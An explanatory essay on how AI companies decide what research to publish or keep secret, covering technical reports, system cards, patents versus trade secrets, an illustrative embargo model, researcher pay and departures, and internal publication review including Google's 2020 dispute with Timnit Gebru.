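# Publication, Secrecy and Employee Speech at AI Companies

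## What AI companies publish and what they keep secret

AI companies do much of the research in their field and decide which results to release. The most closely watched are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. Industry, rather than universities, produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations University's summary of Stanford's yearly *AI Index*. Most of what outsiders know about the most capable systems therefore comes from documents that the companies chose to write.

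A modern language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. To rebuild one, an outsider would need the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the training data, the training method and a lot of computing power, or compute. Checking a claim about a finished model takes less, sometimes only access to the model and the exact test settings.

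### Forms of disclosure

The fullest disclosure is a research paper published with its code and data. Outside reviewers have usually read the paper, and anyone with enough compute can rerun the work to check the results. Such disclosure is uncommon for large language models, but in February 2024 Cohere For AI, the research arm of a Toronto startup, released a multilingual model called Aya with its training datasets so that others could recreate it, as Hemmadi reported in *Publish or profit* (2024). Even when a company releases its data, the published version of its research may differ from the one it sells. ServiceNow, a business software firm, told Hemmadi that it replaces its proprietary datasets with public ones before publishing.

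A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before or without peer review. If the authors describe their method in detail, other researchers can write their own code and test the idea. If the test fails, those researchers may not know whether the idea was wrong or whether they missed a small choice the authors didn't mention.

A technical report is a company's own document about a model, released without outside peer review, though it often looks like a preprint. The quality of these reports varies widely. *The novelty exposed* (2026) coded 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. The 2020 report on the ELECTRA model supported both of its claims to a new method with controlled comparisons, and its experiments were run more than once. The 2022 report on the MVP model fully disclosed the training data but gave neither the amount of text processed nor the compute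 used, and the coders found no evidence in it for either of its two claims.

System cards, which some companies call model cards, cover a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and usually come out with the model. They are little use for rebuilding the model, but a good one is more useful than most technical reports for judging whether it is dangerous. Companies follow no common template. When *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documents of five leading developers, OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, including attempts by several outside organisations to provoke harmful behaviour, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised topics such as the model's environmental footprint. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than half the time. A reader who finds no biological-risk test in a card cannot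 tell whether the company skipped the test or left out the result.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a blog post with figures on how well the company's models predict the next fragment of text. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Labs normally guard such numbers as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times noted in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026). The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Pachocki accepted that the release would help competitors. OpenAI measured the models on its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz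 pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores shift with the dataset and with the way a model splits text into fragments.

The least informative form of publication is a product launch alone. Users can test how the model behaves but learn almost nothing about how the company made it. Testing a model well is also difficult. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 213 test results for GPT-5, 87% of them from parties other than OpenAI. A total of 202 results were missing the randomness setting, the maximum answer length, or both. On one mathematics test, MATH-500, scores from three organisations ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

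Outsiders could verify little about some models launched in 2026. Google, for example, at first offered its Gemini 4 Argon model only to selected cybersecurity workers, so the published results were Google's own, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026).

Open weights, a model's trained parameters released for anyone to download, are hard to place on this scale because they disclose some things and not others. Outsiders can run, inspect, alter and test the model without the company's permission, which no paper allows, but they still cannot see the training data or recipe. A company can also decide separately for each model whether to release the weights. Meta released its small Muse Glimmer model under a permissive licence in August 2026, as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest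 model* (2026). Three weeks later it launched the much stronger Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to release the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### What companies commonly withhold

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known list of omissions. OpenAI gave no further details about the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The company said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

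The report was still long, and much of it was informative. OpenAI gave GPT-4's scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam where it placed around the top 10% of test takers, and attached an extensive system card. It also described how it had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from much smaller models. The forecast used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI showed that the forecast worked, but it didn't give the values of the constants, and it hid the actual amount of compute by scaling the axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. It also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data, but it didn't release the data, so nobody else can repeat the check.

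AI companies still usually withhold details about their training data and compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers, found companies most opaque about these two topics and about how people use the models after release. Companies have a legal as well as a commercial motive to keep training data secret, since it may contain copyrighted work. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, noted that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did not reply when an interviewer asked whether the company could rule out pirated material. Companies also disclose model size and architecture less often than they used to. Meta used to write at length about how it built its models, but it described the first Muse Spark only as small and fast, according to LeMagIT's *Muse Spark* (2026).

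Companies seldom report failed experiments in any of these documents. A list of them would save a rival money and help a scientist judge how much luck lay behind a reported success. Companies also appear to withhold results that embarrass them, though the evidence for this is testimony. Researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News's *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* (2025).

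AI companies' trade secrets often overlap with the information outsiders would need to judge a model's dangers. This causes problems when a company invites a third-party assessor, an outside organisation, to examine its models or safety practices. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new assessors, but leaves the methods and conclusions to them. OpenAI said that it usually removes confidential information. In one report on an incident involving its AI agents, it also changed the structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers maintained that their main conclusions remained intact.

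### From open publication to selective release

In the 2010s, corporate AI research looked much like university research. Technology firms hired academics by offering them higher pay and promising that they could keep publishing, as Albergotti (2024) recounted in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. OpenAI (2015), then a non-profit, said in its founding announcement that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

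In June 2017 eight Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, a new way for a model to process strings of words. OpenAI used it to develop the language models behind ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. Partly because a competitor had built such a successful product on Google's published research, the company told its researchers early in 2023 that they could publish AI papers only after it had had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* (2023), citing the Washington Post.

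The GPT-4 report followed in March. Sutskever, who had co-signed the 2015 announcement, said of the old policy, "Flat out, we were wrong," and argued that very powerful AI would be too dangerous to open-source. He also conceded, in remarks Mollman quotes, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

Albergotti found that by early 2024 top firms were asking staff to keep their accomplishments secret. Anthropic said it would still publish all its safety research but hold back findings on capabilities. In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly had a six-month publication embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces Financial Times text in which one researcher there said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." That October, Stanford HAI's *Universities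 Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) reported drastic cuts at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research unit. Meta had been the main supporter of openness left among the large American firms, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Later that year, though, Meta released the Muse Glimmer weights and OpenAI published perplexity figures.

### Self-governance

No general law requires companies to publish their research. Each company sets its own rules and can change them. Google's 2023 products-first rule and Anthropic's line between safety and capabilities research were both internal decisions. Companies apply their rules through publication review, the process for deciding whether and when a researcher's paper can be published.

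Companies also make promises to the public, but these can be weak. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other developers made a voluntary pledge to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a simplified six-page one three weeks later, as Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

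Governments do constrain how AI companies document models and release products. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and Constantin points out that the exemption for open-source models does not cover those the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026). A company can obey both measures and still keep a scientific discovery secret indefinitely.

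### Secrets, criticism and pay

Employees may know things that their company does not publish. Two kinds of contract terms limit what they can say about the company, and people often confuse them. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids employees to reveal the company's non-public information, such as an unpublished training recipe. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

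A ban on criticism is different from a duty to keep secrets, as a case at Google DeepMind shows. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and said that in principle her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Anyone who reads the news could object to that work without revealing a secret. Still, one document can contain both terms. A former colleague, Andreas Kirsch, found the ban on criticism in a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it dropped the post-employment part for new hires.

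AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights that vest, meaning that employees earn them in instalments over several years. A company may ask departing employees to sign a contract called an exit agreement. They face more pressure to sign if refusing could cost them their vested equity, the part they have already earned.

The less a company publishes, the more outsiders depend on its staff to learn what happens inside. Outsiders therefore have to follow both what the company decides to release and what its staff may say.

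## What a company gains and loses by publishing

A company that publishes a finding gives it to competitors who did not pay for the research. Economists call the resulting benefit to rivals and the public a spillover. Companies publish anyway when they expect to gain more than they give away, which depends largely on how soon rivals would have found the same thing themselves.

### The gains

In the 2010s, the clearest gain from publishing was easier hiring. Technology firms could recruit academics more easily if they let them keep publishing, since papers help researchers get their next job. Papers also show candidates what a lab works on and who they would work with.

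Papers also build a company's reputation. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) found that papers at top AI conferences received 115 citations on average if a company was involved and 38 if not. Most of the gap arises because companies hire strong researchers. To remove that effect, Yue compared the company and university papers of 3,965 researchers who worked for both at the same time and wrote papers with both teams. Their company papers still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical method. Yue attributes this to the data, engineers and computing power that companies have and universities lack. But Yue could count only the papers that companies had allowed to be published, and citations don't measure revenue.

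Outsiders may also improve a published idea. Yann LeCun, who co-founded Meta's research lab FAIR, recalls an example in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*. Yoshua Bengio's university group drew researchers' interest to attention mechanisms, which direct a model to the most relevant parts of its data. Google's researchers then built the transformer from these mechanisms, and Google later used it in a language model called BERT.

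Distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, has a similar history. Researchers at Cornell developed the idea in the 2000s. Geoffrey Hinton's team at Google extended it to neural networks, using Google's private speech and image data, and posted a paper in 2015. According to Yue, a conference rejected the paper, but it had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, notes that AI companies now routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for sale.

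Companies that publish can work with universities more easily, which may benefit their research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared AI papers and the code attached to them, and found that mixed teams from companies and universities were more successful in both. Good researchers may be more likely to join such teams, so the comparison doesn't prove that collaboration helps.

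A company can gain when other people use what it has made. Meta gave away PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, and so many researchers adopted it that new recruits usually know it before they arrive. Outside programmers also find and fix its faults. A company can also give away one product to sell another. Google and Amazon rent out computing power, so a free model can earn them money if customers run it on their machines. A start-up without data centres has less to gain from this.

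### The losses

The main loss is that rivals copy the method. A detailed paper saves them the cost of the successful experiment and of many failed ones. How much this hurts the company depends on whether rivals have the staff and compute to use it. OpenAI had both when it built ChatGPT on Google's transformer. In 2025 Meta pushed FAIR to contribute more to Meta's products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors, according to The Information.

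Publishing can also affect how investors see a company. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) put OpenAI's reported value at about $852 billion and said that the company had confidentially filed in June 2026 to go public. Investors who pay such a price are betting that rivals can't soon match the company, so a paper that helps rivals catch up makes the investment look worse. But publishing an impressive result without the method behind it may make the company's lead look longer. There is little direct evidence on the size of either effect.

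### Why patents protect AI methods poorly

In principle, a patent lets a company publish and keep its advantage. The inventor describes the invention publicly, and in return the state lets the inventor stop others from using it, usually until twenty years after filing.

Google both patented and published the transformer. It filed its first patent application on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before the paper came out. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), one of the resulting American patents, lists as inventors the same eight people who wrote the paper. In August 2017, while Google was still waiting for the patent, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) explained the design on the company's research blog and reported that it beat earlier kinds of network at translation.

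The original transformer has an encoder, which reads the input, such as an English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the output, such as a German translation, one piece at a time. Both use self-attention. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a word's query with the key of each word it may use, then adds up those words' values, giving more weight to closer matches. The first claim in the 2020 patent covers a decoder that applies self-attention to the words it has already written and also receives a representation of each part of the input.

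OpenAI's GPT models have a decoder but no separate encoder, so lawyers could argue about whether that claim covers them. Google did not get a separate patent on "decoder-only" networks (Patent Leaderboard, *Issued Patents All Time*) until January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It applied for a Canadian patent on the original design in 2018 but did not receive it until October 2023 (Google, 2023), when transformers were already standard across the industry.

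Patents on AI methods are hard to enforce because the owner has to show that a rival uses the method, and the rival trains its models inside its own data centres. BlueIron IP, a firm that advises companies on patents, argues that a patent is unenforceable in practice if the owner can't detect infringement from outside. Companies therefore have another reason to leave the architecture out of their technical reports, since describing it could reveal infringement. Detection is less of a problem for the transformer, because many companies openly say that they use it (it is the T in GPT). Even then, suing is risky, because the defendant may sue back over its own patents or persuade a court that the patent is invalid.

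American courts have also limited what companies can patent. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled in a case between Recentive Analytics and Fox that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. The court accepted that improvements to machine learning itself may qualify, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025). The ruling therefore threatens patents on uses of AI more than patents on designs like the transformer.

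Lawsuits over AI patents are still rare. American examiners granted more than 32,000 patents in the main AI class in 2025, up from 426 in 2008, but owners filed only 53 district court suits over such patents that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026). In the great majority of concluded cases, the parties settled, the owner dropped the suit, or the defendant showed that the patent was invalid. Owners have done better before the patent office's appeal board, where they have won at least in part in most cases. Alexis Cohen, the lawyer who wrote the article, expects many more suits within a few years, as happened with smartphones.

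AI companies mostly patent products rather than the science behind their models. PatentVest, a patent-analysis firm, counted 69 families of related patents at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 and acquired the other 20 by buying two companies. PatentVest reports that none covers a model's architecture, its pretraining recipe or a method for making it behave as intended, although its own table lists six filings under "training/scaling/safety". Most of the patents cover features that a competitor could see and copy, such as the way ChatGPT edits a document. Anthropic had about 17 families but had filed only about one itself, on an agent that operates a computer. Both companies may have newer, unpublished filings, since patent offices keep applications secret for about eighteen months.

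Publishing can be a cheap defence against other people's patents, because nobody can patent a method that is already public. PatentVest notes that OpenAI published its work on training models from human feedback without patenting it, so nobody, including OpenAI, can patent it now.

Trade secret law suits hidden methods better. The owner doesn't have to register or reveal anything, and the protection lasts as long as the method stays secret. The owner does have to guard the secret and be able to say exactly what it is. Applied Predictive Technologies, a software firm, lost a case in the Federal Circuit because it had not defined its alleged secrets well enough, according to Bloomberg Government. The law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it leaves a large gap in the owner's protection because a rival that works out the same method independently can use it freely.

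### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a company has found a better way to train its models. While only it knows the method, it earns an extra p a month. Rivals will find the method independently after T months, ending that income. If the company publishes, rivals have the method at once, but the company gets a one-off benefit B from recruits, reputation and the other gains above. B shrinks the longer the company waits, and shrinks a lot if rivals find the method before it publishes.

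The company can publish now and earn B, or keep the secret for good and earn p × T. It can also set an embargo, a fixed delay before publication. It then earns p a month until the embargo ends or rivals find the method, plus whatever B is worth when it publishes.

The following figures are invented. Let p be $10 million, and let B be $50 million now, $40 million after six months, and $10 million if rivals got there first.

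| Months until rivals find the method (T) | Publish now | Six-month embargo | Permanent secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **$50m** | $40m | $30m |
| 7 | $50m | **$100m** | $70m |
| 12 | $50m | $100m | **$120m** |

If T is 3, the company with an embargo earns $30 million from three months of secrecy and $10 million from a paper that comes too late to be first. If T is 7, it earns $60 million from six months of secrecy and $40 million from a paper that is still first. With these figures, publishing now is best if rivals need less than four months, an embargo is best if they need between four and ten, and permanent secrecy is best if they need more than ten.

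Companies don't know T in advance. If this company thinks that 3, 7 and 12 months are equally likely, it can expect $50 million from publishing now, about $73 million from secrecy and $80 million from the embargo. The embargo is the best choice in only one of the three cases, but it is never the worst. This may be part of why embargoes appeal to companies that can't tell how close their rivals are.

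The model holds p constant, although newer methods may soon make a secret worthless. It covers each finding separately, although a paper about one method may help rivals find the next, and may lead outsiders to improvements that the company can use. It also leaves out changes of plan. A company could keep a finding secret until a rival publishes it and then release its own version, which would earn the company $10 million more than permanent secrecy. But if the rival also keeps the finding secret, the company won't know when its advantage has ended.

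The model also includes only the company's financial gains and losses. It leaves out what everyone else gains from the spillover and any harm from misuse of the method.

### How long a secret lasts

Staff moves shorten T. Noam Shazeer, the first inventor on Google's transformer patent and a co-leader of its Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June 2026. Within a day of that news, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, also left Google for Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). People who move are not allowed to take documents or reveal trade secrets, but they remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months of work.

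Secrets can also leak without any employee leaving. A product that answers questions from the public may reveal its hidden instructions, known as the system prompt. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, has sued over alleged theft of its secrets. It cited its limits on access to its system prompt and its monitoring of suspicious activity as evidence that it had guarded them, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting AI Innovation* (2025).

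Independent discovery is harder to observe, because nobody can check what would have happened if a paper had not been published. The transformer patent gives some idea of how close other groups were. It cites a paper from March 2017, two months before Google's first application, in which researchers outside Google used a form of self-attention to represent sentences. It also cites a February 2017 paper on attention in language models. Neither group had built a transformer, but Google might have had only a year or two before somebody else did. In that case, Google gave up less by publishing than ChatGPT's later success suggests.

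A company also gives information away when it releases a product. Rivals learn that something is possible, and they can distill the company's model by training their own models on its answers. Beck Reed Riden writes that courts have not yet settled how trade secret law applies to this kind of distillation.

The first reasoning models show how short a company's lead from a secret method can be. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the model's full reasoning from users and said little about the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI had been using its method internally for some time before September, so its whole lead lasted longer than four months, but only about four months of it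 came after launch, when the method could earn money from customers.

A company that publishes only a model's output avoids giving rivals a product to study. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

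Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a reader can check a proof without knowing anything about its author. OpenAI got the credit for the results, while rivals learned that such a system could exist but not how to build one, and they couldn't distill it without access. In the terms of the model above, OpenAI earned part of B and kept earning p. Outside mathematicians can build on the theorems, but they can't try the system on their own problems or study how it fails, so they depend on OpenAI for what they know about its failures. Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the system about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on fewer than one in ten.

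### Why companies that are behind often publish more

A company that trails the leaders gains little from secrecy, since the leaders probably have an equally good method already. It may also need recruits and attention more than they do. If p in the example is $1 million instead of $10 million, publishing now beats the six-month embargo at any T, and it beats permanent secrecy unless the secret would last more than 50 months. A trailing company can also hurt the leaders by giving away something close to what they sell.

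The same reasoning applies to open weights. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, also released strong models' weights with technical reports. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest closed models. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) says that companies like DeepSeek showed that strong reasoning models can cost far less than people had assumed, and that open-weight releases have given more people access to systems nearly as good as the best.

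Chinese companies have a further reason to release weights. Many foreign businesses would hesitate to send their data to a server in China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. This also reduces the load on the developer's chips, which American export controls have made scarce. The developer can still charge customers who would rather not run the model themselves. And it keeps its training data private, which, according to Foley & Lardner, becomes more valuable as systems grow more capable.

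Being behind doesn't always make a company open, though. Meta was trailing OpenAI and Anthropic when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and the weights it released that August were for a much smaller model. Google was one of the strongest AI companies in the world when it published the transformer. It had little reason then to expect that anyone could turn the design into a product that threatened its business, so p would have looked small.

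### Publication as part of researchers' pay

If researchers value publishing, a company that forbids it should have to pay them more. Ordinary salary data can hide this, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, in this case biologists looking for work after a postdoctoral position. Each person's ability is the same across offers, so differences in pay better reflect differences between the jobs.

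Stern found that job offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he excluded offers from universities. The result appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. In effect, scientists gave up some salary to keep doing science in the open. He studied biologists more than twenty years ago, so the direction of the effect probably carries over to AI better than its size does.

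Researchers differ in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in their publishing rules. The extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and some saw writing papers as a burden. A company could therefore keep its research secret cheaply by hiring people who don't care about papers. But abler scientists wanted more compensation, because they cared more about publishing. The offers were hypothetical, and people may act differently when offered real jobs.

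Sauermann and Roach concluded that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. The AI industry has since tested that conclusion with very high salaries. Meta has offered rivals' researchers as much as $100 million. A premium for giving up publishing that would matter a great deal to a biologist can be a negligible part of such an offer. Researchers' reasons for wanting to publish also matter. Those who want to contribute to public knowledge are harder to compensate than those who want papers mainly to get a better job, since the latter may not need papers if every competitor already wants to hire from their lab.

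The wages researchers ask for depend on a company's whole publishing policy, not on a single paper. To use invented figures again, suppose that a ban on publishing makes 300 researchers each ask for another $100,000 a year, or $30 million in total. In the 12-month case above, permanent secrecy earned $20 million more than an embargo. A ban that protects one such finding a year would therefore lose money, while a ban that protects five would bring in $100 million, well above the added wages.

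### LeCun's departure from Meta

Some prominent researchers have left after their employers tightened publishing rules, but they usually had other reasons too. LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 as the first director of FAIR (Fortune, 2025). In 2025 Meta began requiring an extra review of FAIR's papers before publication. Six people told The Information that some members of the lab saw this as a new restriction on their freedom. Two said it bothered LeCun so much that in September he talked to colleagues about possibly stepping down as FAIR's chief scientist. In November he confirmed that he was leaving the company.

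The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises a Financial Times interview in which LeCun puts more weight on other things. Meta had made him report to Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old executive whom he called inexperienced in research. He said that Llama 4's published test results had been "fudged a little bit", and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then lost confidence in everyone involved. He also believes that large language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while Meta was betting heavily on them.

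LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying a different approach, with systems that learn how the physical world works (Fortune, 2025). The extra review was probably a real grievance, but he would have had strong reasons to leave without it, and no publication policy would have settled a dispute about what Meta should build.

One of LeCun's complaints does concern speech. He said that people at Meta would probably have liked him to stop telling the world that language models are a dead end, but he did not say that anyone had ordered him to stop.

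### Google DeepMind's staff losses in 2026

Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. The ratio in 2025 was about 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. DeepMind's share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, though a share can fall simply because newer companies are growing fast.

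Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. When the rules became public in 2025, DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. But over the same period, ChatGPT's release also started a commercial race, Google reorganised the lab around its Gemini models, and rivals began to offer very high pay.

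Nolan spoke to three current and two former employees about the departures. They cited aggressive offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. One former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Limits on publishing are part of that change, but researchers who wanted to choose their own projects could have objected to it even if Google had let them publish everything.

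Where people went is better evidence of why they left than the timing of their departures. Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. None of these was an obvious choice for someone who mainly wanted to publish freely. Anthropic had said it would hold back findings on capabilities, OpenAI had withheld its models' basic details since GPT-4, and Meta had just added its extra review. Money, shares and a place at a faster-growing lab explain these moves better. The wish to publish freely may have been stronger among people who started their own companies, such as David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and left to found Ineffable Intelligence. But founders also gain control over their research and a large stake in the business.

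If publishing limits drove people out, departures should be highest in the fields where the limits were strictest. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo applied to some papers on generative AI. Specialists in large language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of Zeki's leavers and 15.6% of its joiners, while DeepMind's position improved in robotics and in machine learning for science. Zeki calls the difference between leavers and joiners a net loss, but about two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, so it probably still gained such specialists in absolute numbers. Rivals also most need these specialists for their own models, so poaching could explain the pattern as well as frustration over publishing limits could.

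## How a paper is approved, delayed or blocked

Before researchers at a frontier lab can submit a finished paper to a journal or conference, it has to pass publication review by colleagues from outside the project. These reviewers may judge whether the work is sound, as academic peer reviewers do, but they also decide whether the company wants the results to be public.

Companies rarely describe how they approve, delay or block papers. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, former researchers, and a 2020 dispute at Google in which both sides discussed the review procedure.

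### The path of a paper

Authors usually have a deadline when they seek approval for a draft, because each big AI conference accepts papers only once a year. At Google in 2020, authors submitted drafts through an internal approval system. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, wrote that the company required two weeks for the review. He said the reviewers included other researchers, social scientists, ethicists, and advisers on policy, privacy and human rights.

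In a large company, a manager normally reads the paper first. Lawyers look for inventions to patent before publication, personal data, and statements that a regulator or an opponent in court could use against the company. Product staff look for unannounced features and methods that the company wants to keep secret. Communications staff think about how a journalist would report the findings.

These reviewers can approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or block it. Some changes are small, such as deleting the size of a model, but others alter what a reader learns, such as deleting the name of the product in which the authors found a fault. If the paper has outside authors, the company may also tell its own staff to take their names off, and the outside authors can then publish without them.

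Each additional approver makes a refusal more likely. Researchers at Google DeepMind often have to convince several staff members to let a paper be published, according to a Financial Times article quoted on Slashdot. If four reviewers each approved nine papers in ten and judged independently, only about 66% of papers would get through (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real reviewers often agree with each other, so the true loss is probably smaller. But authors also learn what reviewers object to, and don't write some papers as a result.

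Authors who disagree with a decision can argue with the reviewers or go to a more senior manager. Staff describe informal pressure like this, not an appeal to somebody independent. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update* (2025) he wrote that he had managed to publish his papers only by being willing to "force my way through", whatever the rules said. A well-known researcher with other job offers can do that more safely than a junior one. Resigning doesn't free a researcher to publish the paper, because the employer normally owns the work.

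### Rivals, danger and embarrassment

Reviewers may hold back a paper because it would help rivals, create a danger, or embarrass the company. These objections call for different remedies. An embargo can be enough for a method that rivals will soon find themselves. A description of how to make a model give dangerous answers does less harm once the developer has fixed the fault. A result showing that the company's model is worse than a competitor's stays embarrassing for as long as the company sells that model, and cutting technical details from the paper doesn't change that.

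Outsiders can roughly judge the reason a company gives for delaying or blocking a paper. Reviewers probably have some other motive if they cite competition when the paper contains no method, or cite danger without ever saying when it will have passed.

A single paper often raises competitive, security and commercial objections at once. Suppose researchers find a short phrase that makes their company's chatbot reveal private training data. If they publish it, rivals would learn something about how the company built the model, attackers could use the phrase, and customters might leave. A reviewer who is mainly worried about losing customers can object by citing the risk of attacks, which is also real.

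Security researchers who practice responsible disclosure tell the developer about a fault privately, wait for a fixed period, and then publish. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, normally gives other companies 90 days. Without a fixed period, the developer could keep the fault secret indefinitely by never repairing it.

### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper argued that these models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and produce fluent output that people mistake for understanding. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

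Google approved the paper and the authors submitted it to a conference. Managers then told them to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's staff. Dean said this was because the authors had shared the draft one day before the deadline instead of two weeks. Reviewers from several departments read it afterwards and decided that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone the managers had consulted. She said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave, and Google accepted her resignation.

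Gebru says Google fired her and that she did not resign. In her account, she asked for an explanation of the decision and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google wouldn't give one, and Google responded by ending her employment immediately.

Dean's objection about missing references is a weak reason to withdraw the paper, because authors can usually add references before publication and conference reviewers routinely ask them to. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Google's complaint about late submission was fair if most authors gave two weeks' notice, but employees who protested Gebru's treatment said late submissions were common.

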